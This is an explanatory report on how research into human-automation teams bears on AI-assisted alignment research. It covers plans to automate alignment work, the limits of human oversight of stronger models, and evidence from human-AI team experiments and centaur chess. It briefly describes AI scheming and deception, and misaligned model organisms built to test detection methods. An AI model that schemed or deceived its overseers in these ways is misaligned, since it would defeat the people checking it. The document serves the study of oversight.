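# What research on human-automation teams predicts about AI-assisted alignment research

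## What human-automation research studies, and how AI is used in alignment research

Human-automation research studies how people work with machines that do part of a job for them, and how this affects the quality of the work. It began with pilots and plant operators and has since extended to doctors, drivers and chess players. AI alignment research is a much younger field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. AI companies now use AI systems for a growing part of this research, so alignment researchers spend more of their time directing, reading and correcting work done by machines. Pilots have worked this way for decades, and researchers have measured how it affected their attention, judgement and skill.

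### What alignment researchers do

Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how capable it is or how moral its user is. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that an aligned system might be too stupid to do what its user wants, or might loyally run a phishing attack for a scammer.

Much of the daily work in alignment research is running experiments. Researchers change how a model learns and measure how its behaviour shifts. Some deliberately train a model to misbehave so they can test detection methods on a known fault. They call such a model a model organism, a term taken from biology. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a 2026 project on a technique for getting a language model to report behaviours it picked up in earlier training.

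Alignment researchers use evaluations to measure how AI systems behave. Some are fixed sets of test questions, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards). Others are longer simulated conversations in which one AI system tries to provoke another into bad behaviour. Theorists study when a way of supervising AI would still work on a system more able than its supervisor. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Theorists try to work out whether the honest side would win.

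Somebody must then combine this evidence and decide whether a new model is safe to use. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment can be a long written argument (a safety case), a risk report or one person's judgement. The paper calls writing the code for an experiment a crisp task, because experts can agree on whether the code works. Deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is a fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria of success and experts may disagree.

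### The plan to automate the work

In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out a three-part plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. The company would train AI systems on human feedback (people's ratings of the systems' output), train AI to help people give that feedback when the output was too long or difficult to judge unaided, and train AI to do alignment research. They knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. They proposed to build a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people can, and to have that system look for the solution.

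The plan depends heavily on Leike, Schulman and Wu's belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". If they are right, human researchers can gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it. The plan also assumes that a fairly narrow system, with human-level ability only in the relevant subjects, would be sufficient and easier to align than a general one. They listed ways they might be wrong. The least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous if it was not properly aligned, and an AI assistant with subtle biases could pass them on in amplified form to the people it was helping.

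A year later, in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a new team to pursue this plan, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then and four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They argued that existing methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people will not reliably be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team's first goal was therefore to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI could then run on vast amounts of computing power. To check that this researcher was itself aligned, the team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods would detect them.

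OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, before the four years were up and after both leaders had left. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team with the same aim. Transformer reports that he thinks nobody is ready to align systems smarter than people, and that he hopes for the "much easier" step of building a model that is as good at alignment research as his colleagues and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

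Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's staff copied short pieces of code out of chatbots from 2023 to 2025. They then began using coding agents (models that act on a computer by themselves, step after step), which could edit whole files. By mid-2026 agents ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a target of building an automated "research intern" within a year. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met this target, meaning that it had a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of human labour. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether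 to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which the company notes could also be an alignment researcher.

One reason for using AI in alignment research is a shortage of researchers. Transformer estimates that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI released its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025, still a small fraction of AI research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. They would like to give the well-specified problems to AI and have people work on the vaguer and riskier ones.

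The other reason is that alignment research done at a human pace will fall behind if AI speeds up the work that makes models more capable. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). In August 2026, Anthropic gave this reason for automating alignment research, saying that safety work has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt it can.

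### Three uses of AI, and four levels of automation

Human researchers work with AI in three different roles in alignment research, and evidence about one role does not necessarily apply to the others.

AI can work as a researcher's assistant. The researcher chooses the question and designs the study, and the model writes code, starts the runs, diagnoses crashes and plots the results. The researcher knows what each piece is for and usually finds out soon whether it works.

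AI can also help a person who is judging AI output. Oversight means checking and correcting what an AI system does, and when AI helps people with the checking, it is usually called scalable or amplified oversight. In early versions at OpenAI in 2022, one model wrote chapter summaries so that a person could judge the summary of a book without reading the book, and another wrote critical comments on its own answers to point people to the flaws. The person has to reach a verdict while seeing a machine's assessment, much like a doctor reading a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious spot.

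In the third use, an AI system, sometimes called an automated alignment researcher, does the research and people review it. Wen and colleagues gave a team of agents, each a copy of Anthropic's model Claude, the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This setup stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. People chose the problem and the measure of success, and the agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments, analysed the results and shared their findings on a common forum. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then set such agents to work on ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reviewer of this kind of work sees a finished study and may never see the many small choices that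 went into it. Bowkis and colleagues expect that at a late stage of automation, human researchers will resemble a funding body that assesses the results of its grants.

In *Automation collapse*, Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton set out a finer scale of four levels, which the Transformer article cites. They take automating AI safety to mean developing a procedure that takes in data and produces safe, highly capable AI systems. The levels differ in who devises that procedure and how people check it.

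| Level | Who devises the procedure | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People; AI fills in many details | That the details cannot compromise the safety of the procedure |
| 2 | AI, perhaps following a rough idea from people | Test results from the systems that the procedure produces |
| 3 | AI, which may also invent new kinds of experiment | The procedure itself and the reasoning behind it, as well as the test results |
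| 4 | AI | Nothing; people trust the AI to know when it is right |

Scalable oversight belongs to level 1 in this scheme. Transformer also puts nearly everything that companies had already automated at level 1, including the use of language models to interpret other models' inner workings and the use of agents to audit new models for bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues' agents come closer to level 2, since they searched for training methods themselves and a test score determined which were good. Irving, Korbak and Hilton leave level 4 aside because it requires more capable AI than these plans normally start with. They think level 2, which their title refers to, "collapses" into level 1, because a procedure that people trust only for its test results needs the same scrutiny as one that people wrote.

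### The study of people and automation

Engineers were drawing up scales like this long before language models. During the Second World War the US military employed psychologists to find out why trained pilots crashed working aircraft, and they traced some of the causes to the cockpit, such as two similar levers side by side with very different functions. In 1951 one of these psychologists, Paul Fitts, edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement) and what machines do better (speed, routine, calculation). In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a ten-step scale that runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where operators misread the state of their reactor, researchers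 studied control rooms as much as cockpits.

The central question is still who should do what. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, divides this question into parts. One is the level of automation, meaning how much control the machine has over a given task. The level can differ between stages of the same task, so a machine may gather the information while a person decides and acts, or the reverse. Another is timing. In adaptive automation the system determines when to take over or hand back control, and in adaptable automation the person does. A third is how detailed the person's instructions must be, from programming every step to naming a goal. A researcher who gives an AI agent a one-sentence instruction and leaves it to work overnight has made a choice about all three, perhaps without noticing.

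Critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods object that the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable, as if a task could move from one to the other without changing anything else. Defenders such as Mica Endsley and David Kaber reply that the scales give the vague term "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and that the level can change from moment to moment. They also argue that without some such scale, nobody could systematically study how automation affects people.

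The evidence comes from three kinds of study. In simulator experiments, people fly a simulated aircraft or run a simulated plant with an automatic system. The experimenter varies what the system does, often making it fail at a chosen moment, and records whether and how quickly people notice, their workload, and how well they know what is going on (their situation awareness). These experiments allow clean comparisons, but participants may expect trouble, and failures usually happen far more often than in real life. Field data, such as accident investigations and incident reports, cover professionals doing their real work, but seldom show what the same people would have done without the machine. Trials, which are common in medicine, fall between the two. Some doctors or cases get the machine's help and others do not, often at random. Trials measure the average effect well, but unless they are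 very large, they are poor at detecting rare disasters.

Five terms recur in this research. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar city might find the hotel sooner with a navigation app than without it.

Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, is a stricter standard than augmentation because the team must do better than its better member alone. An experienced taxi driver who uses the app's traffic data, but overrules the app on days when there is a football match, may beat both the app's route and the driver's usual one. The difference matters when deciding who should do what. Suppose a proofreader finds 80 of 100 misprints, a program finds 90, and the two together find 85 because the proofreader rejects some of the program's correct finds. The program has augmented the proofreader, but the pair would have to find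 more than 90 to be complementary, and the publisher would have done better to use the program alone.

Automation complacency is checking a usually reliable system too little to notice its failures. For example, someone whose rent has been paid automatically for years stops checking their bank statements and misses a failed payment.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, a driver follows a navigation app into a street, past a sign marking it closed. Similarly, a writer leaves "form" in place of "from" in a sentence that plainly reads wrong, because the spelling checker has not underlined it. Automation bias differs from complacency, in which the person does not look at the other evidence.

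Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice because a machine now does the work. For example, a shopkeeper who used to add up bills in her head no longer can after ten years of using an electronic till.

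## When a team beats its better member

In the proofreading example, the pair can find more than the program's 90 misprints only if the proofreader catches some of the ten that the program misses. Researchers can't tell from the two members' scores whether this happens, so they look at which mistakes each member makes.

### Opportunity and override risk

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same questions separately. Each question falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the person, the machine, both or neither answered it correctly.

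| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | Both right | Opportunity |
| Person wrong | Override risk | Both wrong |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines opportunity as the share of questions that the person gets right and the machine gets wrong, so the person could correct the machine. Override risk is the share that the machine gets right and the person gets wrong, so the person could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Both were above 10% in the paper's tasks, in which people check AI output.

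If *b* is the share of cases that both get right, *o* is opportunity and *r* is override risk, then the person's accuracy is *b* + *o* and the machine's is *b* + *r*. The machine is therefore the better member exactly when override risk is larger than opportunity.

Routing is a rule that decides, case by case, whether the person's or the machine's answer counts. It makes no difference when both are right or both are wrong. Perfect routing picks the right answer whenever either member has it, and so reaches an accuracy of *b* + *o* + *r*. That is *o* more than the machine alone and *r* more than the person alone. If the machine is the better member, *o* is the smaller of the two shares, and if the person is better, *r* is. Either way:

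gain of perfect routing over the better member = the smaller of *o* and *r*

A team therefore has most to gain when its members are about equally good and make different mistakes. A machine that is right 99% of the time leaves an opportunity of at most 1%, however good the person is. (The formula assumes that the team gives one of the two original answers. Two partners who talk a problem through may find an answer that neither had alone.)

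In practice the person usually does the routing, and makes mistakes. Suppose the person correctly overrides the machine in a fraction *c* of the opportunity cases and wrongly overrides it in a fraction *f* of the override-risk cases. Compared with the machine alone, the team gains *c* × *o* and loses *f* × *r*. It beats the machine only if *c* / *f* is larger than *r* / *o*.

### A weak person and a strong machine

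In an invented example, a machine answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 60. Both are right on 55 questions, only the person on 5, only the machine on 35, and neither on the last 5. Exactly one of them is therefore right on 40 questions, and the team's score depends on how it settles those.

| Who decides | Right, of the 5 only the person knew | Right, of the 35 only the machine knew | Total right, with the 55 |
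|---|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 0 | 35 | 90 |
| Always the person | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| A coin toss (average) | 2.5 | 17.5 | 75 |
| Perfect routing | 5 | 35 | 95 |
| The person, choosing correctly four times in five | 4 | 28 | 87 |
| The person, with only two wrong overrides | 4 | 33 | 92 |

Perfect routing, which uses the correct answer whenever either member has it, gets 95 questions right, so a person who gets 40 wrong could still improve on the score of a machine that gets ten wrong. Choosing between their answers by coin toss would give an average score halfway between theirs, far below the machine's.

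The fifth row is closer to real life. This person settles 32 of the 40 disputed questions correctly, three fewer than they would by always siding with the machine. The team scores 87, which is 27 better than the person and 3 worse than the machine. The person has seven times as many chances to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, and the two look the same to the person because in both cases the machine has given a different answer. A person who catches four of the machine's errors improves on its score only by wrongly overriding it at most three times in the 35 disputes where it is right.

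The same judgement would be enough for the team to beat the machine if the person knew more. Suppose the person gets 85 right and the machine still gets 90. Both are right on 80, only the person on 5, and only the machine on 10. Choosing correctly four times in five when only one of them is right now gives the team 92.

### What 106 experiments found

The largest test of whether real teams behaved like this before language models became common is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate experiments. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three databases for experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. They kept only those that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, which left 74 of the 5,126 papers they found. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many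 experiments compared several versions of a task or system.

An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare results measured on different scales, such as the accuracy of diagnoses and the quality of essays. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team against its better member | Team against the person alone |
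|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

On average, then, the AI augmented the person, but the pair fell short of complementarity (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.39 to −0.07).

The largest factor was which member was better alone. Teams gained when it was the person and lost when it was the AI. The arithmetic of routing treats the two members alike, so the asymmetry must come from how the experimenters set up the teams. In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. If people mostly keep their own answers, a stronger person is already near the best single score and needs only to accept an occasional good suggestion, while a weaker person loses most of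 the benefit of the AI's better answers. Another reason, which Thomas Malone gave in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than their better member on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options or give a number. They did better on creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image, although this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally. A person can supply the idea for a picture while the machine fills in the routine detail, whereas in most decision experiments both members made the whole decision and one of the two answers had to be discarded.

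Telling people how confident the AI was and showing them an explanation of its answer are popular remedies, but neither made a detectable difference to complementarity.

Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. In one, by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, an AI system learned both to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. It classified the images on which it was predicted to be more accurate and passed the rest to the person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another experiment, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries people wrote themselves. Dividing the work therefore doesn't guarantee that a team will beat its better member, but Hemmer's experiment shows that work can be assigned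 without relying on the weaker member's judgement.

### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with two tasks from a single study. When the task was to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the pair 69%. When it was to identify birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and the pair 90%. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, but the pair beat its better member only in the task where people were more accurate than the AI.

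The original study, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), shows that relative skill was not the only factor. The experimenters made up the AI's answers and gave it the same accuracy in both tasks. Each participant saw 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten from two known weak spots. In the review task, the weak spots were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some also saw a note on each weak-spot item giving the AI's accuracy on items of that type.

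The figures of 69% and 90% appear to come from the people who got the notes. In both tasks, people who saw only the AI's answer did not score significantly better than people working alone, and on the woodpeckers they scored worse. Participants could tell these birds apart unaided, but they followed the AI's wrong answer when it came without a note, and adding the note corrected this.

The notes helped much less with the reviews. People with notes followed the AI more on ordinary reviews, which raised their overall score, but they did no better on the reviews that carried a note. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by answering the opposite. People apparently did not do this, and their own judgement, at 55% accuracy, was little better than guessing. A warning that the AI is probably wrong is therefore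 useful mainly to people who have a better answer of their own.

Even when people are the stronger member of the team, AI help may not improve their accuracy. In a third task, people classified satellite images correctly about 90% of the time without help, and neither the AI's answers nor the notes changed this significantly.

### How far to trust the average

The average covers very different results. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between effect sizes comes from real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% of the effect sizes were positive. The overall loss stays between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single experiment or paper they leave out. They found no sign of publication bias in the results on complementarity. On augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which suggests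 publication bias, so the figure of +0.64 may be too high.

A more serious worry is that the loss may apply mainly to older AI. Experiments published in 2020 showed a loss of 0.56 and those from 2021 a loss of 0.47, but the effect was about zero in 2022 and a gain of 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes that the 2022 and 2023 studies together show no overall effect. Experiments with simple statistical models averaged a loss of 0.59, and those with deep learning, the family that includes language models, averaged a loss of 0.02.

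The benefit to people hardly changed from 2020 to 2022, but teams went from not beating the AI alone to beating it by a wide margin (+0.82). This suggests that the change did not come from people learning to work with better machines. One likely explanation is that more of the later experiments used AI that was worse at the task than the participants were. If so, the losses should return as the models get better.

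Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments were unfair to the human participants. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that a typical participant came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. The team's effect relative to its better member was +0.30 when people received both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback.

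This would explain why explanations had no effect on average. An explanation gives people a clue to when the AI fails, but they have to see some outcomes to learn whether the clue is good. The evidence is thin, because the positive figure rests on 24 effect sizes and is not reliably different from zero. No experiment varied only the feedback, and Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that do.

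The referees also raised objections, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published with the authors' replies as *Peer Review Information*. One referee argued that average accuracy misses the main reason for keeping people involved. Hospitals and courts insist on human judgement because they fear rare and terrible mistakes, not because it raises the average, and an error rate of 0.1% can be enough to cripple a software system. The authors agreed that this matters and added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by severity, but they did not re-analyse the experiments using such measures.

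The objection is strong. In the invented example, the person who scored 87 with the machine caught four errors and introduced seven. If each error caught would have done twice as much harm as each error introduced, the team was worth having despite its lower score. But this holds only if people catch the more harmful errors, and the meta-analysis has no evidence that they do. *Confirmation bias* cites one discouraging result, from a 2021 study by Han Liu and colleagues. They tested teams on examples unlike those the AI had learned from, where one would expect a person to be most useful, and the teams still did not beat the AI alone.

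Another referee objected to the paper's original name for augmentation, "weak synergy", arguing that a strong AI that raises a weak person's score is doing what Google, Word and Photoshop do, and that nobody calls that synergy. The revised paper dropped the name. A third referee asked for separate results according to whether the person or the AI was better alone. The revised paper includes them, and the estimates, −0.53 where the AI was better and +0.39 where the person was, are close to those in the main analysis.

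### Experiments with language models

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier review for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. Its AI agents search for new experiments, read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. On average, people did better with AI than without it (+0.53), but teams did worse than their better member (−0.35, or −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments).

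So the loss did not disappear with newer AI. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most researchers still do not test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread papers. The researchers who ran the agents checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent from a different company's model family checked another 30. It disagreed with some decisions about which papers to include but found no wrong numbers. The collection includes only peer-reviewed work, so it also lags behind the models now in use.

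Two other results fit the routing account. Generative AI helped people most where it was better than they were, mainly in decision tasks. Teams also came closer to beating their better member when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, although experiments that divided the work this way may differ from the others in other respects too.

*Generative AI and Creativity*, a separate review by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), covers 28 studies of creative work with 8,214 participants. AI alone and people alone were about equally creative (−0.05), and people with AI did better than people without it (+0.27). These figures suggest that the pair may also beat AI alone, as one would expect of two equally good members, but they don't establish it because they come from different sets of experiments. The ideas of people who used AI were also much more alike (−0.86 for diversity).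 A research field that relies on people having different ideas could therefore be worse off even if each person's work improved.

The average loss has clear exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. People also did much better with a small and fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, than without it, and the large gap between the two models' own scores shrank once each had a human partner. The paper attributes the gains to people drawing useful material out of the model and checking it for errors, rather than simply adopting its answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it probably leaves a human partner more room to improve on its answers than a current model does.

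### The prediction for oversight

A person who reviews an AI system's work normally makes the final decision, as participants did in most of these experiments. The reviewer can improve the result while they are more accurate than the model on the question. Once the model is more accurate, the reviewer's disagreement is poor evidence that it is wrong. They then need other evidence, such as a list of the model's known weaknesses, a test its answer has to pass, or experience of how similar cases turned out. They also need to be able to give a better answer in the cases where that evidence points to an error.

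The research therefore predicts that when people can overrule a model that judges more accurately than they do, the final verdicts will be less accurate than the model's own, unless something shows people when to overrule it.

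## Chess: what people added as engines improved

Participants in the previous section's experiments typically came for a single session, so the results don't show how a team changes as its machine improves. Chess has a record of such changes, because people and programs have competed as teams since 1998, and in that time the programs went from roughly the level of a world champion to far beyond any person.

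A chess engine is a program that searches through possible continuations and gives each position a score. People and engines both have Elo ratings, which summarise past results in one number. A keen club player might have a rating of 1,600 and a grandmaster 2,500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three points from four games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

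### Advanced chess in León

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. He then proposed advanced chess, a form of the game in which each player consults an engine as a partner and decides the moves. Players already used chess computers as practice opponents. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) found that this practice improved their play but did not teach them to exploit typically human mistakes.

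Kasparov played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998 against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and the engine Fritz 5, and in two of the six games they could also look up positions in a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. It could not show whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone, because both sides had a person and the same engine.

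### The freestyle tournaments

The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments from 2005 to 2008. An entrant could be a person, an engine running by itself, or any combination of people and engines.

Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first event under the name ZackS. They had ratings of 1685 and 1398 and used three computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had his own engines and a colleague rated above 2600. Hydra, an engine that ran on special hardware with up to 32 processors, entered once with human help and once without. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both entries went out early.

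The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose up to three candidate moves, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. They split the analysis between themselves and compared how different engines scored the resulting positions. They had learned how each engine evaluated particular types of position, and they tried to look further ahead than the engines calculated. Stephen had also played hundreds of practice games with the opening they used in the decisive game against Dobrov. At one point in that game, almost every engine ranked the same move first, but the pair chose another, which they thought would force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square.

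The story suggests that skill with engines can make up for a large gap in chess skill. But the evidence comes from one tournament, decided by short matches, and ChessBase's *Fall of the favourites in PAL/CSS Freestyle* reports that the pair tried "again and again" to repeat their success and could not. The same article calls a strong player with an engine the ideal team.

Shoresh and Loewenstein write in *Modeling the Centaur* (2025) that human-engine teams, which players call centaurs, consistently won these eight events. The list of winners supports this for seven of the eight.

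| Event | Winner | Who or what was playing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2005) | ZackS | Two amateurs with several engines |
| 2 (2006) | Zor_champ | The engine Hydra; human role unclear |
| 3 (2006) | Rajlich | A team led by Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka |
| 4 (2006) | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek with engines |
| 5 (2007) | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen with engines |
| 6 (2007) | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich with an engine |
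| 7 (2007) | Ibermax | Anson Williams with engines |
| 8 (2008) | Ultima | Eros Riccio with engines |

The second event is the doubtful case. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) calls the winner a team but mentions nothing that a person contributed, and lists of champions name the player as Hydra. Among about 150 participants, Rajlich came second with Rybka's help, and Rybka alone came third. The organisers then planned to increase the time per game from 45 minutes to 60, and the bonus for each move, so that people could play "a more constructive role". The advantage of having a person on the team therefore depended partly on people having enough time.

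Engines also did well on their own in later events. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first among 112 entrants in the sixth event's qualifying tournament. It came only sixth in the final, which the Rajlichs won. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Arno Nickel (2014) answered "yes, but..." when considering whether teams had been better than engines. The teams' lead was larger in tournaments where everyone played everyone, because they could prepare for each opponent.

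Tournament placings depend on a few games and some luck, so Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from the eight tournaments and almost as many by engines playing alone in the same years. If teams and engines had been equally good, each would have filled about half the top places for move quality.

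Teams took eight of the top ten places and 85 of the top 100 when players were ranked by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish. They took slightly fewer than half when players were ranked by the average size of their errors, whether or not Regan adjusted the errors for how one-sided the position was. The first measure counts how often a player finds the best move, while the two error measures also count how bad the other moves are. A team that usually finds the best move but occasionally makes a large mistake would produce this pattern, although Regan did not test that explanation. The engines with the smallest errors came mainly from test matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, more than any team had, so part of their advantage may come from the extra time.

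### Which human skills counted

If amateurs could beat grandmasters, skill at chess might no longer matter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this by following 112 players through three kinds of tournament. In conventional chess, they played unaided. In team chess, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, people selected the engine, adjusted its settings and built the databases it used, and the engine then chose every move.

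In conventional games, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher (183 points) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In team games this effect almost disappeared, and in engine games the researchers found none. The engine's rating did not predict results either, probably because everyone could download a strong one cheaply.

Past success in the same format did predict results. A player one standard deviation better on this measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a team game and 8.4 percentage points less likely to lose an engine game. In team chess, this ability was unrelated to chess rating, and in engine chess the relation was, if anything, negative. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of these 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and only six had an official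 chess rating, averaging a modest 1,994.

The researchers conclude that a new skill, working with engines, replaced the old one. But they measured this skill only through players' earlier results, which a fast computer or a good private database would also consistently improve. They controlled for the number of games a player had played but not for hardware. Their sample has only 122 games of engine chess, and they report finding no account of how people add value in it. Strong players left team chess over the years, which could have weakened the link between chess rating and results, but the link was also missing in the first four years.

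Cramton and Stephen were much weaker than a grandmaster, but they knew their openings and could tell which lines deserved a closer look. The lack of a link between chess skill and results among tournament players therefore does not show that someone who knows no chess could do the human's job.

### How the lead disappeared

By 2014 engines were much stronger. Thirty invited players competed in that year's Freestyle Battle, most of them as human-engine teams. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had won 24 games against engines playing alone, lost 13 and drawn 59. This lead is small, and two equally good sides would split the decisive games at least this unevenly about one time in ten. Teams also had the white pieces, which move first, in 54 of the 96 games, and they scored 20 of their 24 wins with them. Nickel, who directed the event, concludes that the teams' advantage lay mainly in exploiting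 a good opening and almost disappeared without one.

His list of useful human contributions includes deciding how long to spend on a position, sending the engine deeper into a critical line, comparing several engines, picking between moves that the engines scored as equal, and applying general knowledge of structures. Little of this resembles choosing a move on its merits. Each intervention also had drawbacks, since people made operating mistakes, used up time, and interrupted analysis that might have found the right move by itself.

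In one game, Erdogan Günes had a winning move that depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. His engines scored the position as a draw, so he trusted them and chose a different move. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the winning move, and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to rank it first. When the tester entered the first few moves of the line by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. A player who suspected that the line was good could have confirmed it in time with the engine, without being able to calculate it unaided.

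In 2017 an engine called Zor won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-engine team came third. A participant's table in Ozymandias's *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gives Zor 11.5 points after 20 rounds, from three wins and 17 draws, and the best team 11, from two wins and 18 draws. Ozymandias points out that Zor was paired with two much weaker opponents, the second of whom repeated the first one's losing line for 26 moves. The event is therefore poor evidence that Zor was better than the best teams, but by then those teams had no visible lead over an engine that played without human attention.

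### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, time hardly limits what a person can contribute. Players in the world championships of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) have 50 days for every ten moves, and the rules allow engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship (2020–2022), and his *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) describes what people could still find.

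Before engines began to use neural networks, Edwards could still win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game he reached a position covered in a well-known opening book. The book and the engines of the time favoured a continuation that left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could then block the position and draw, so he played a different move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for the engines to find. In a 2017 game he prepared a new move, which he calls "human inspired and computer confirmed", that appeared to lose a piece unless one looked several moves deeper.

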